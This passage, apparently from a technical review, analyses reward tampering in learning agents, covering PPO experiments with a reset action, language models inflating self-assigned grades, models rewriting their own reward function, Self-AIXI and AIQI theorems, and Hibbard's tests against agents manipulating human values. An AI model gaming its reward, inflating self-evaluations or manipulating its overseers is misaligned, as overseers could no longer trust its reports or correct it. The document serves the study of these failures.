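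Each need $h_k$ starts at 0.5, grows over time and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The internal reward at each step is the fall in $D = \sum_k h_k^2$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate values cancel out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T \leq 3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$$

The agent can therefore collect at most 0.75 in internal reward. Metoyer then added an action that resets all three needs to zero, which gives the agent a reward equal to the whole current value of $D$. The table shows how many runs solved the task after two million training steps. "Normalised" means that PPO rescaled its training signal within each small batch of data.

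| Growth of needs per step | Normalised | Solved without reset | Solved with reset | Steps spent on reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 1/160 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 9.6% |
| 1/40 | Yes | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 27.0% |
| 1/40 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 18.9% |

In total, agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action and in 2 of 80 with it. In KeyCorridor, where the agent has to find a key and fetch a ball from behind a locked door, agents succeeded in all 20 runs without the reset action and in none of the 20 with it.

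The failed agents could have earned more by solving the task. In all 200 DoorKey layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by using the reset once or twice and also solving the task, while an agent that never solves it can earn at most 0.75. The failed agents hadn't become fixated on the reset either. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions would use it on 14.3% of steps, and two of the four groups used it less often. Their behaviour stayed close to random overall, and Metoyer concludes that PPO failed to learn the task, not that it learned to tamper.

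The result shows that limiting the reward available from tampering may not protect an agent that learns by trial and error. It is weak evidence about a reward maximiser's incentives, because a planner with an accurate model should compare the two totals and solve the task.

A small penalty for tampering worked much better. With slow-growing needs and normalisation, a penalty of 0.01 per reset raised the number of solved runs from 1 to 3 out of 20, and a penalty of 0.1 raised it to all 20. Metoyer had predicted that agents would still fail at 0.1.

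A reward selected for helping agents learn can still have such weaknesses. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used an evolutionary search to set the twelve parameters of a similar internal reward, scoring each candidate by how well PPO learned two tasks. Agents trained on DoorKey with the selected reward solved it in 20 of 20 runs. When Metoyer retrained them with a free reset action, only 4 of 20 succeeded.

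The average success rate over all of training fell from 0.829 to 0.136. Agents with no internal reward averaged 0.286, so agents now did worse with the internal reward than without it. Yet the reset had raised the internal reward per episode only from 0.592 to 0.637. The search ran without the reset, so it could not screen out rewards that were vulnerable to it. Both studies use the same basic PPO set-up, and other learners might perform better.

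### Language models that grade themselves

In the experiments of *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, the agent can tamper simply by writing down a number. Two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, trained with REINFORCE for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic and summarising news articles in one sentence. There were three conditions:

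| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What determines the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

On the summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average external score, was about 0.92 on summaries in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. Llama's control over its reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation. The other 0.55 also occurred in the Honest condition, where the grade had no effect on the reward.

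Some of that remainder may come from the scoring method. The external score for summaries measures how much their wording overlaps with a reference text, so a good summary in different words can score low, and a model that graded it fairly would appear overconfident. Inflation in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20 on the film reviews, which have clear right answers. Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so tampering did not always replace doing the task.

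These models did not have to find a way to the reward channel or plan ahead, because every answer included a grade. The result is therefore consistent with Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to it, but it doesn't show that the models would look for new ways to raise their reward.

An experiment by Denison and colleagues in 2024 comes closer to testing this. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), they trained language models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. The models then sometimes rewrote their own reward function, which they had never been trained to do. This happened in less than 1% of cases, but it continued even after the models were retrained not to game the earlier environments or trained to be harmless. The review describes this as a weak positive signal,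 with the caveat that such a training sequence may not arise naturally.

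## Whether predicting its own actions changes an agent's incentive

When AIXI evaluates an action, it assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. Self-AIXI instead predicts its later actions from its earlier ones. This could affect how it values a tampering plan that takes several unrewarded steps, since an agent that expects to abandon such a plan halfway will assign it little value.

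### How Self-AIXI chooses an action

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), give Self-AIXI two Bayesian mixtures. One is AIXI's mixture of environments, ξ. The other, ζ (zeta), is a mixture of policies that predicts the agent's own actions:

$$\zeta(a \mid h) = \sum_\pi \omega(\pi \mid h)\, \pi(a \mid h)$$

Here $\omega(\pi \mid h)$ is the weight of the candidate policy $\pi$ after history $h$. Each time the agent acts, Bayes' rule shifts weight toward the policies that made that action more likely. Suppose a cleaning robot starts with two equally weighted candidates, one that always cleans and one that cleans half the time. After it cleans once, their weights become 2/3 and 1/3, and the predicted probability that it will clean again rises from 75% to 83%.

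The agent then takes the action

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a)$$

where $Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a)$ is the discounted reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. The agent optimises only this one action. The chosen action is at least as good as the average action under ζ, and it becomes new data for ζ. The self-model can therefore learn to predict an agent that keeps making small improvements.

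Catt and colleagues wanted an ideal agent that relies on learning as much as possible, because a pure planner throws away its calculations after every observation. They left the goal unchanged, so $Q_\xi^\zeta$ is still a sum of the rewards the agent receives, whatever their source.

### The theorem and its conditions

Their main theorem states that Self-AIXI's value approaches AIXI's:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, V_\xi^*(h) - V_\xi^{\pi_S}(h) \,\right] \to 0$$

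The average is over the histories that Self-AIXI produces in the true environment. If the theorem applies and AIXI would expect to gain substantially by tampering, Self-AIXI must eventually expect to gain about as much, which it can do only by tampering too. The theorem has three conditions:

- The true environment is among the candidates in ξ.
- Self-AIXI's own policy is among the candidates in ζ.
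- The agent is "sensible off-policy", a condition on the value it would lose by departing from its usual behaviour.

The mixture must contain the agent's own policy, but that policy depends on the mixture, so the condition is circular. Catt and colleagues did not identify a set of policies that meets this condition. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reflective oracle can provide such a set. A reflective oracle, which Reflective AIXI also uses, answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle.

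To state the off-policy condition, let $\Delta(h) = V_\xi^*(h) - V_\xi^\zeta(h)$ be the gap between AIXI's value and the value of the predicted policy. From some step onward, the condition requires

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \sum_e \xi(e \mid ha)\, \Delta(hae)\right] \leq (1 + \alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(hae)\right], \qquad 1 + \alpha < \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

The left side is the largest average gap that any action leads to. The right side uses the average gap after the action Self-AIXI actually takes. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the condition allows the first average to be at most about 1% larger than the second. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in exotic cases. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) follow the researcher Cole Wyeth in calling the proof's assumptions unjustified.

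The theorem also measures both values with the mixture ξ, which may be wrong about actions that the agent has never tried. A second theorem covers rewards in the true environment, but it requires ξ to predict accurately what would happen if AIXI took over from Self-AIXI. An agent that had never touched its sensor might lack the evidence for such predictions.

### A plan that the agent may not finish

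In the earlier example, honest work gives the agent a reward of 0.5 per step, while tampering gives nothing for five steps and then 1 per step. Over 100 steps, honest work yields 50 and tampering yields 95. If AIXI is certain that tampering works, it starts tampering at once.

Self-AIXI must also consider what it will do after the first step. Let $q$ be the probability, according to its self-model, that it continues at each of the other four steps. If it stops, it returns to work for good. The self-model also predicts that the agent will never tamper after an honest step, so an honest first step is worth 50. Giving up after one step leaves 49.5, after two steps 49, and so on. Compared with honest work, starting to tamper therefore gains

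$$47q^4 - 0.5\,(1 + q + q^2 + q^3)$$

The break-even point is $q \approx 0.36$. The right-hand column below shows how many tampering steps the agent would have to take by accident, for instance through random exploration, before it chose to complete the plan.

| Predicted chance of continuing at each step ($q$) | Gain from starting | Starts? | Accidental steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.55 | No | 3 |
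| 0.2 | −0.55 | No | 2 |
| 0.25 | −0.48 | No | 1 |
| 0.5 | +2.0 | Yes | 0 |
| 1 (the same as AIXI) | +45 | Yes | 0 |

At $q = 0.25$ the agent doesn't start the plan, because its self-model predicts only a 0.4% chance of finishing. But if it takes the first step by accident, taking the second is worth 0.08 more than returning to work, and the advantage grows with every further step, so the agent finishes the plan despite that prediction.

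Self-prediction can therefore stop an agent from starting to tamper, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer honest reward. For the same reason, the agent would not start a legitimate plan with the same rewards. For example, if the designers rewarded it for finishing a five-step repair, a $q$ of 0.25 would keep it from starting.

### Self-doubt that never goes away

At $q = 0.25$, an agent that never explores might never correct its self-model. It works at every step, as its self-model predicts, so it never learns what it would do after one step of tampering. It sees no benefit in changing its next action, even though AIXI could earn 45 more reward.

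The convergence theorem appears to rule this out, but only because of the off-policy condition. Catt and colleagues do not make the following argument, which can be derived from their definitions. Let $a^*$ be AIXI's best action, and suppose that it looks worse than average under the predicted policy, so that $Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a^*) < V_\xi^\zeta(h)$. Then

$$\Delta(h) = Q_\xi^*(h, a^*) - V_\xi^\zeta(h) < Q_\xi^*(h, a^*) - Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a^*) = \gamma \sum_e \xi(e \mid ha^*)\, \Delta(ha^*e)$$

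The last equality holds because both action values include the same immediate reward, which cancels. The expected gap after $a^*$ is therefore larger than $\Delta(h)/\gamma$. In the example, where $\gamma$ is effectively 1, the gap is 45 before the agent starts tampering and 45.48 after its first step.

If AIXI's best action looks worse than average only occasionally, the off-policy condition may still hold, since it concerns averages. But if this happens at every step from some point on, the left side of the condition is always larger than the present average gap divided by $\gamma$. To satisfy the condition, the average gap along the agent's own path would then have to grow by a factor of at least $1/(\gamma(1 + \alpha))$ per step. This factor is greater than 1, and the gap cannot keep growing because values lie between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore assumes that this persistent case does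 not occur.

Kim and Lee remove the off-policy condition by having Self-AIXI pick a random action with probability $\tau$. They prove that the value this agent achieves eventually comes within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value in the true environment, where $\varepsilon$ depends on $\tau$. The proof still requires the true environment and the agent's own policy to be among the candidates.

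This result makes eventual tampering more likely. With a discount factor of 0.99 and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, working honestly forever has a value of 0.5, while starting the five-step tampering plan has a value of $0.99^5$, or about 0.95. If the plan always remains available, an agent within 0.1 of the best possible value must achieve at least 0.85, so it cannot keep working honestly forever.

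Getting there may take a very long time. With $\tau = 0.01$ and four actions, exploration gives each action a probability of at least 1 in 400, so a given sequence of five actions might have a probability as low as 1 in $10^{13}$. Kim and Lee's bound on the agent's errors about such a plan grows by the same factor. In practice the agent might need far fewer accidents, as the table shows.

### Safety claims and benchmark results

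Catt and colleagues describe some "favorable safety properties" of Self-AIXI. It rests on well-understood principles and separates its beliefs about the environment from its beliefs about its own policy. They argue that this separation makes the agent easier to interpret and verify, because people can analyse the self-model on its own. They say these advantages disappear if a black-box predictor replaces the Bayesian self-model.

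"Self-Predictive Universal AI" doesn't claim that Self-AIXI avoids reward tampering. Inspecting the self-model might reveal that an agent expects to complete a tampering plan, but it could also give false reassurance. In the example with $q = 0.25$, an inspector would see a 0.4% chance of completion just before the agent completed the plan.

They also tested an approximation, MC-Self-AIXI, against MC-AIXI-CTW. Both agents use the same tree search, but MC-AIXI-CTW simulates random actions, while MC-Self-AIXI predicts its own actions with a context tree. Both ran 500 simulations per decision. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000 of 10,000 steps, from a single run on each problem.

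| Problem | MC-AIXI-CTW | MC-Self-AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn Poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 Grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

Self-prediction helped in the last three problems and made no significant difference in the first two. These results show that a self-model can make a planner more efficient, but they come from single runs, so we can't tell how much the scores vary. They are weak evidence about the one-step agent in the theorem, because MC-Self-AIXI still searches many steps ahead. None of the five problems offered a way to tamper.

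A self-model could make a tampering plan easier or harder for such a planner to find. If the self-model gives each action in a five-step plan a probability of 0.5, about one simulation in 32 includes the plan, compared with one in 1,024 when the planner chooses randomly among four actions. If it gives each action a probability of 0.05, the rate falls to about one in 3.2 million. An agent that had already tampered would find the plan again easily, while one that had long worked without tampering might overlook it.

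### Hibbard's self-modelling agent

*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) had already proposed an agent that predicts its own future success instead of planning for it. Hibbard was concerned with agents that can improve themselves. An agent with limited resources can't simulate what it would do with a faster computer, but it can learn from experience how much extra resources help. He compares this to predicting a chess program's rating from the depth of its search.

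At step $t$, the agent looks back at each earlier step $i$ and calculates how well things went from there:

$$\frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, u(h_j)}{1 - \gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

where $u(h_j)$ is the utility of the history up to step $j$. The denominator scales a short record up to an endless one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, three steps of utility 1 add up to 2.71, and dividing by 0.271 gives 10, the total for an endless run of 1s. The agent adds these past values to its observations, finds the most probable program that explains both, and uses the program to predict the value that would follow each possible next action. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

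If $u$ is the reward received, this agent still has an incentive to tamper. Successful tampering raises past values of $u$, so the model learns that such actions lead to high values. Because the model gives more weight to short programs, it tends to explain the agent and its surroundings together, so the agent may learn about tampering by watching others do it.

Hibbard replaces reward with the value that the agent's model simulates people assigning to events. The agent would no longer benefit from forging a reward signal, but it could still change the people. If it always used the latest human values, it would gain by making people easier to please. If it evaluated all outcomes by the values people held at one moment, it might alter its own program to stop its designers' scheduled updates to those values.

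His solution is to keep updating the values but give an action a value of 0 if it changed people's values in its own favour. The agent compares two evaluations of the same events, one by people as they were before the action and one by people at a later step $n$. Let $\delta_n$ be the later evaluation minus the earlier one. Hibbard offers three possible tests:

1. No $\delta_n$ is positive.
2. The sum of all $\delta_n$ is at most zero.
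3. The sum is at most zero when later steps count for more, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Suppose an agent's campaign annoys people at first and then wins them over, so the differences are −0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The campaign passes the second test because the sum is −0.1. It fails the first test, and the third because the weighted sum is 0.2. The strictest test would block the most manipulation, but it would also penalise an agent for teaching people something that made them appreciate the results more.

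The penalty applies to past actions, so the agent must generalise from them to avoid new kinds of manipulation. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that it will, and suggests estimating the probability instead. The tests also depend on the agent's simulation of people, which may be inaccurate. Self-prediction contributes nothing to this safeguard, which Hibbard adapted from his earlier design for an agent that plans ahead.

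### Self-AIXI and the pursuit of control

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that Self-AIXI seeks power for its own sake as well as to gain reward. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next. A robot has 3 bits of empowerment if it can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable outcomes, and none if nothing it does makes a difference.

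They add a term to Self-AIXI's decision rule:

$$\arg\max_a \left\{ Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a) - \lambda \ln \frac{\pi^*(a \mid h)}{\zeta(a \mid h)} \right\}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new term. When $\lambda$ is 0, the rule is unchanged. They show that a quantity called variational empowerment equals empowerment minus a measure of how much ζ differs from $\pi^*$. This difference shrinks to zero as Self-AIXI learns to act optimally, and they conclude that the agent maximises empowerment. In their example, an agent can enter either of two regions with equal short-term reward, and it prefers the one where it has more control.

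The shrinking difference shows that variational empowerment becomes an accurate estimate of empowerment, but not that the agent moves to places where empowerment is high. A robot in the locked cupboard could learn to predict its own optimal behaviour perfectly, which would bring the difference to zero, and it would still have no empowerment.

The added term is also hard to interpret. It requires the optimal policy, which the agent is still trying to find, and its effect depends on the sign of $\lambda$. Suppose the optimal policy gives action A a probability of 0.9 and action B a probability of 0.1, while ζ gives each 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the term subtracts 0.59 from A's score and adds 1.61 to B's, which pushes the agent away from optimal behaviour. The main text uses a positive $\lambda$, but part of the appendix describes $\lambda$ as negative.

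Reward remains part of the objective throughout, and Hayashi and Takahashi suggest adjusting $\lambda$ so that reward eventually dominates. They report no experiments. A real drive for empowerment would probably strengthen the incentive to gain control of the reward channel, since that control would let the agent bring about more. It might also discourage an irreversible delusion that froze all the agent's percepts, because the agent's actions would then no longer affect what it observed.

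### Agents that treat their actions as evidence

Self-AIXI has separate beliefs about itself and its environment. Meulemans and colleagues, who mainly study groups of agents that have to predict one another, combine the two in a single mixture of "universes", each of which predicts both the agent's actions and its percepts. The value of a universe is still the discounted sum of rewards, and each reward is part of a percept, so an agent can still raise its value by falsifying its percepts.

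However, the agent's own actions can now change its beliefs about the world. Suppose an agent considers two universes equally likely. In one, its sensor is easy to tamper with, and the agent has an 80% chance of starting to tamper. In the other, tampering always fails, and the chance is 20%. Such a link could arise if careless designers tend to produce both weak sensors and agents that tamper. When the agent considers tampering, it treats the action as evidence, and the probability of the vulnerable sensor becomes

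$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

AIXI and Self-AIXI would leave the probability that tampering works at 0.5, while an agent that treats its own action as evidence would raise it to 0.8. This difference can change the decision. Suppose the agent faces the same five-step plan with a horizon of twelve steps, and returns to work if tampering fails. Honest work earns 6, while the attempt is worth 5.25 at a probability of 0.5 and 6.3 at 0.8. If later steps provide no further evidence, only the agent that treats its action as evidence would try to tamper. If its action were instead evidence that tampering fails, that agent would be less willing to tamper than AIXI.

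The same reasoning applies to copies of an agent. Meulemans and colleagues discuss the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its twin's choice will cooperate, because it expects the twin to make the same choice. If tampering required two copies to act at once, this reasoning could help them coordinate without communicating.

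Meulemans and colleagues also define agents that optimise their next $k$ actions and predict the actions after that. In the 100-step example with $q = 0.25$, an agent starts tampering if it optimises three actions, but not if it optimises only one or two. Even a small fixed $k$ may not limit the agent for long, because once the self-model has learned to predict $k$-step planning, optimising another $k$ steps has the effect of planning $2k$ steps ahead, and so on. They show that, under further assumptions, such an agent approaches a planner with an infinite horizon.

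### Predicting reward without a world model

AIQI, the agent that Kim and Lee introduce, has neither a world model nor a model of its own policy. It predicts its future reward directly from its history and the action it is considering. The quantity it predicts is the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps,

$$R_{t,H} = (1 - \gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

rounded down to one of $M$ levels. A Bayesian mixture of predictors gives a probability to each level, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest average. With probability $\tau$ it acts at random. Because the agent learns each total only after $H$ steps, it uses several predictors in rotation, so that each one has complete totals to learn from.

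AIQI predicts and maximises only reward. That reward depends on how the agent behaves later, so AIQI implicitly predicts its own actions. Kim and Lee prove that it eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value if its mixture includes the correct predictor of its own rewards. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, their conditions allow at most one random action in 10,000 steps and require a horizon of at least 917 steps. The agent would then have to tamper in the five-step example, for the same reason as the exploring version of Self-AIXI.

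Kim and Lee also found a case where AIQI fails that closely resembles the tampering example. The environment runs in episodes of $H$ steps and gives a reward only at the end of each. The reward is 1 if the agent chose action 1 at every step, 0 if it started with action 1 but later switched, and a small amount $\delta$ if it started with any other action. AIQI learns from the behavior of another policy, which completes the sequence with probability $\delta/2$ after starting it. If $\delta$ is 0.3, starting with action 1 earns an average of 0.15 in that policy's episodes, while any other start earns 0.3. AIQI therefore avoids action 1, although choosing it at every step would earn 1.

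Designers might use this effect by training an agent on records of people who never complete a tampering plan, but the protection would last only while the agent learned from other people's actions. Once AIQI acts for itself and learns from the results, its random exploration eventually corrects the prediction, and the optimality theorem applies.

Kim and Lee tested a version of AIQI that uses context trees on Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, Kuhn Poker and the 4 × 4 Grid, running each eight times. It did better than MC-AIXI-CTW under a restricted computing budget, mainly because it doesn't have to search. Again, none of these problems gave the agent a way to tamper. Like MC-AIXI-CTW, this version would usually have to experience a lever's effect before it could predict a high reward from pulling it.

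AIQI has no world model, so it also cannot use safeguards such as Hibbard's model-based utility functions. It predicts only the total reward, so designers would have no predicted state of the world to evaluate.

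## Whether a learned universal predictor gets tampering right

AIQI has no world model, and MC-AIXI-CTW's context trees cannot directly represent a camera or a switch. A neural network trained on a wide enough range of data might represent both. An agent that planned with such a network could predict what tampering would do before trying it, much as AIXI could. But the network's predictions come from its training data, which may contain very little tampering.

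### Training on random programs

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to approximate prediction under the universal prior. The method runs random bits as a program on a universal machine, records its output, and trains a network to predict each symbol from the ones before it. A particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so the outputs follow the universal prior without anyone having to calculate it.

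Some programs never stop, so the method limits each program's length, running time and output. As these limits rise, the distribution of outputs approaches the universal prior.

The training rule penalises the network by its log loss, $-\log_2 \rho(x)$, where $\rho(x)$ is the probability it gave to the next symbol $x$. Suppose that 90% of the training sequences that begin with 1111 continue with another 1. The network's average loss is 0.47 bits if it gives this 1 a probability of 0.9, 0.68 bits if it gives 0.99, and 1 bit if it gives 0.5. The average loss is always lowest when the predicted probability equals the true frequency. Here that frequency is the combined weight of the programs that print 11111 divided by the combined weight of those that print 1111, which is exactly the probability that the Bayesian mixture ξ would give.

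Over whole sequences, the network's average loss is

$$\text{loss}(\rho) = \text{loss}(\xi) + D_{\text{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, \rho)$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the mixture and the network, which is zero only if they make the same predictions. Let $\eta$ be an upper bound on this excess loss, which training is meant to reduce. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new sequence by conditioning on it.

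Most random programs print nothing interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that designers can draw programs from almost any other computable distribution, as long as every finite program has some chance of being drawn. The result is still a universal mixture, but for a different universal machine. In their programming language, a better way of drawing programs raised the share of interesting ones 137-fold.

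### What the networks learned

The experiments used sequences of up to 256 symbols and several kinds of network, including transformers (the design behind most language models) and LSTMs (an older design that reads one symbol at a time). In one experiment, random context trees generated the data. The exact solution for such data is the context-tree method that MC-AIXI-CTW uses. The largest transformer matched this method and the largest LSTM came close, so a network can learn from examples what the method calculates.

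We can't make this comparison for random programs, because nobody can calculate the ideal predictions. The networks did beat a loose benchmark that Grau-Moya and colleagues derived from the lengths of the programs. Larger networks predicted better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. Transformers trained on random programs also showed a small gain in accuracy on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

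The networks no longer matched context trees on longer sequences. With 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers failed, while the LSTMs got worse more gradually. The exact method works at any length. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that Bayesian theory guarantees nothing outside the training distribution. A network's behavior there depends on its architecture, even if it matched the ideal predictor perfectly in training.

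Their review also collects evidence that large networks learn very general patterns. A good predictor can compress data by assigning short codes to the data it predicts is likely. Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained only on text, compressed images to 48% of their original size and speech recordings to 21%. PNG, a specialised image format, compressed the images to 62%, and FLAC, a specialised audio format, compressed the recordings to 30%. These figures leave out the size of the model itself, which is far larger than the data. But the review also cites tests in which large language models departed systematically from Bayesian updating.

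*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good compression is weak evidence that a network weights explanations by the length of their programs, because any capable predictor exploits regularities. This matters for the magic box example, where only those weights determine whether the box or the camera explanation is favored. Two networks could compress the past equally well and still make different predictions about what happens when someone holds a piece of paper in front of the camera.

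### Predicting the effects of actions

The sequences in these experiments contained no actions, but a planner needs to know how each action it might take would affect each percept, including the reward. Records of past behaviour don't always provide this information.

Suppose that a lever raises the reward in half of all buildings. The people who produced the training records knew which buildings these were and pulled the lever only there. Every recorded pull then came before a high reward, so a network trained on the records will predict a high reward after any pull. But if an agent doesn't know which kind of building it is in, its pull has only a 50% chance of raising the reward. The network wrongly treats the agent's own pull as evidence that the lever works, as pulls were in the records. Genewein and colleagues describe this kind of mistake as a causal delusion.

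AIXI's mixture avoids the mistake because only percepts, not the agent's actions, change the weights of its candidate environments. A network can learn the same kind of prediction if whoever chooses the actions in the training data has no hidden information about the environment. Genewein and colleagues also describe a proposal by Pedro Ortega, in which an agent learns from whole transcripts but never treats its own actions as evidence. Ortega proved that the total difference between the agent's behaviour and the behaviour it aims for is finite, but nobody had tested the proposal when the review appeared. Training such an agent would require an environment or simulator in which it can act.

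A simpler approach would be to predict actions and percepts together, as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter studied such an agent, called joint AIXI, which plans with a universal mixture over entire histories. They found that it can lose the guarantees of AIXI's mixture.

A candidate can now gain weight by predicting the agent's actions instead of the environment. Suppose that a robot presses a button ten times and a lamp lights up every time. Candidate A predicts with certainty that the lamp will light after each press, but gives each press a probability of only 50%. Candidate B gives the lamp a 90% chance of lighting after each press, but predicts every press with certainty. If the two start with equal weights and only the lamp counts as evidence, A ends up with about 2.9 times the weight of B. If the presses count too, B ends up with about 357 times the weight of A, even though it is wrong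 about the lamp.

A universal mixture also contains a candidate that predicts both the lamp and the presses correctly, provided that the presses follow some computable rule. If they don't, the joint mixture can fail. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment whose percept copies the agent's last action, and prove that for some incomputable sequence of actions, the probability that the joint mixture gives to the correct percepts falls to zero over time. With AIXI's mixture, that probability never falls below a fixed positive number, because the copying environment always predicts correctly and so never loses weight.

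Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial fix. If designers rescale the universal mixture so that its probabilities for the next symbol add up to 1, it learns every deterministic environment whatever the agent does. Neural networks don't need rescaling, since their probabilities always add up to 1. Whether the fix also works in environments with randomness is an open problem, though they think it unlikely.

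The harmful action sequence is a worst case, and joint AIXI might never produce it. Meulemans and colleagues note that Wyeth and Hutter intended the agent to illustrate a failure and did not propose it as a good design. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) explains that the problem arises because AIXI is too complex for its own candidates to predict. A reflective oracle solves this by making the agent's behaviour predictable to the candidates. A network trained on transcripts has no such oracle, so low loss on whole transcripts doesn't show that it predicts the effects of actions well.

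### What a small training error can hide

Suppose the network does learn to predict the right thing, with a small excess loss $\eta$. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) calculated how much harm this excess loss can do, measured by the total squared error of the predictions, when the predictor takes no actions.

On average over environments, the harm is tiny. If environments come up as often as they did in training, the network's total error exceeds that of the ideal mixture by at most $0.69\,\eta$. In a single environment, the guarantee is much weaker. If the shortest program for the environment has $K$ bits, the total error is at most of the order of

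$$K + \eta \cdot 2^K$$

The first term is the usual error from having to learn which environment is the true one. The second comes from imperfect training and doubles with every extra bit. The table shows both for $\eta = 0.001$, leaving out constant factors.

| Complexity of the environment (bits) | Cost of learning | Possible cost of training error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
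| 20 | 20 | 1,049 |
| 30 | 30 | 1.07 million |

Li and Teng prove that nobody can improve the second term in general, because for infinitely many environments some predictor with an excess loss of at most $\eta$ really does this badly. They build the predictor as follows:

1. Choose an environment that prints one fixed sequence, with an opening stretch that is very rare in training. Let $q$ be the probability of this opening under the mixture, say one in a million.
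2. Start with the ideal predictor. Change its next $N$ predictions after the rare opening to even odds, as long as the fixed sequence continues, and leave all its other predictions alone.
3. Work out the cost in training. Each changed prediction adds at most 1 bit of loss, and the predictor reaches it with a probability of at most $q$. The total is at most $qN$, so with $\eta = 0.001$ there is room to change 1,000 predictions.
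4. Work out the cost in the chosen environment. The rare opening is now certain to occur, and each changed prediction has a squared error of 0.5. The total error is 500.

An error of 500 in a one-in-a-million environment adds only 0.0005 to the average error. The proof uses openings that have no short description so that it can relate the rarity of the opening to the complexity of the environment. Hardly any program prints such an opening by chance, so the opening is about as rare as the environment itself.

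The construction shows that low average loss can't rule out such a predictor, but not that training tends to produce one. Real training errors might be spread evenly or fall on environments that don't matter.

Designers can also change what counts as rare. Li and Teng prove that if a family of environments makes up a share $\lambda$ of the training data, the average excess error within the family, compared with an ideal predictor for that family alone, is at most

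$$0.69\left(\sqrt{\log_2 \tfrac{1}{\lambda}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{\eta}{\lambda}}\right)^2$$

If $\eta$ is 0.001 and the share is one in a million, the limit is about 900. If designers raise the share to 1% and train to the same accuracy, the limit falls to about 6.

All these results define $\eta$ by the true average loss, which designers can only estimate from a sample. If a network gives zero probability to a percept that happens to be missing from its training sample, its true excess loss is infinite, even though its measured loss may be very low.

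### When the agent chooses where to go

Suwandi extends Li and Teng's analysis to agents, which can seek out rare situations, whereas a passive predictor encounters them only when the world produces them.

One policy collects the training data, and the agent later follows another. A situation is a whole history plus the next action, and its coverage ratio is how many times more often it occurs under the agent's policy than under the training policy. If the training policy pulled a lever in one episode out of 100 and the agent always pulls it, the ratio is 100.

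The effects of rare actions and rare environments can multiply. Suppose that one environment in 1,000 has a particular type of sensor, and that the training policy interfered with the sensor in one episode in 100, whatever its type. If the agent has already recognised the sensor when it interferes, its situation is 100,000 times rarer in the training data than in its own experience. With $\eta = 0.001$, the total squared gap between the learned and ideal predictions could then be as large as 69. If the sensor looked like any other until after the last prediction that matters, only the rarity of the action would count, and the upper limit would be 0.07. Suwandi proves that the full product is unavoidable for infinitely many computable environments, where the error reaches the order of $\kappa\,\eta\,2^K$ and $\kappa$ is the largest coverage ratio.

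For planning, the error in a policy's predicted value matters more than the error in each percept. Suppose that the total reward in an episode is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any ratio $c$ of at least 1, Suwandi proves that

$$\left| V_\xi^\pi - V_\rho^\pi \right| \leq \delta(c) + \sqrt{0.35\, c\, \eta}$$

The left side is the difference between the values that the ideal mixture and the learned predictor give to the policy $\pi$. On the right, $\delta(c)$ is the probability that the policy ever reaches a situation with a coverage ratio above $c$. With $\eta = 0.001$, the second term takes these values:

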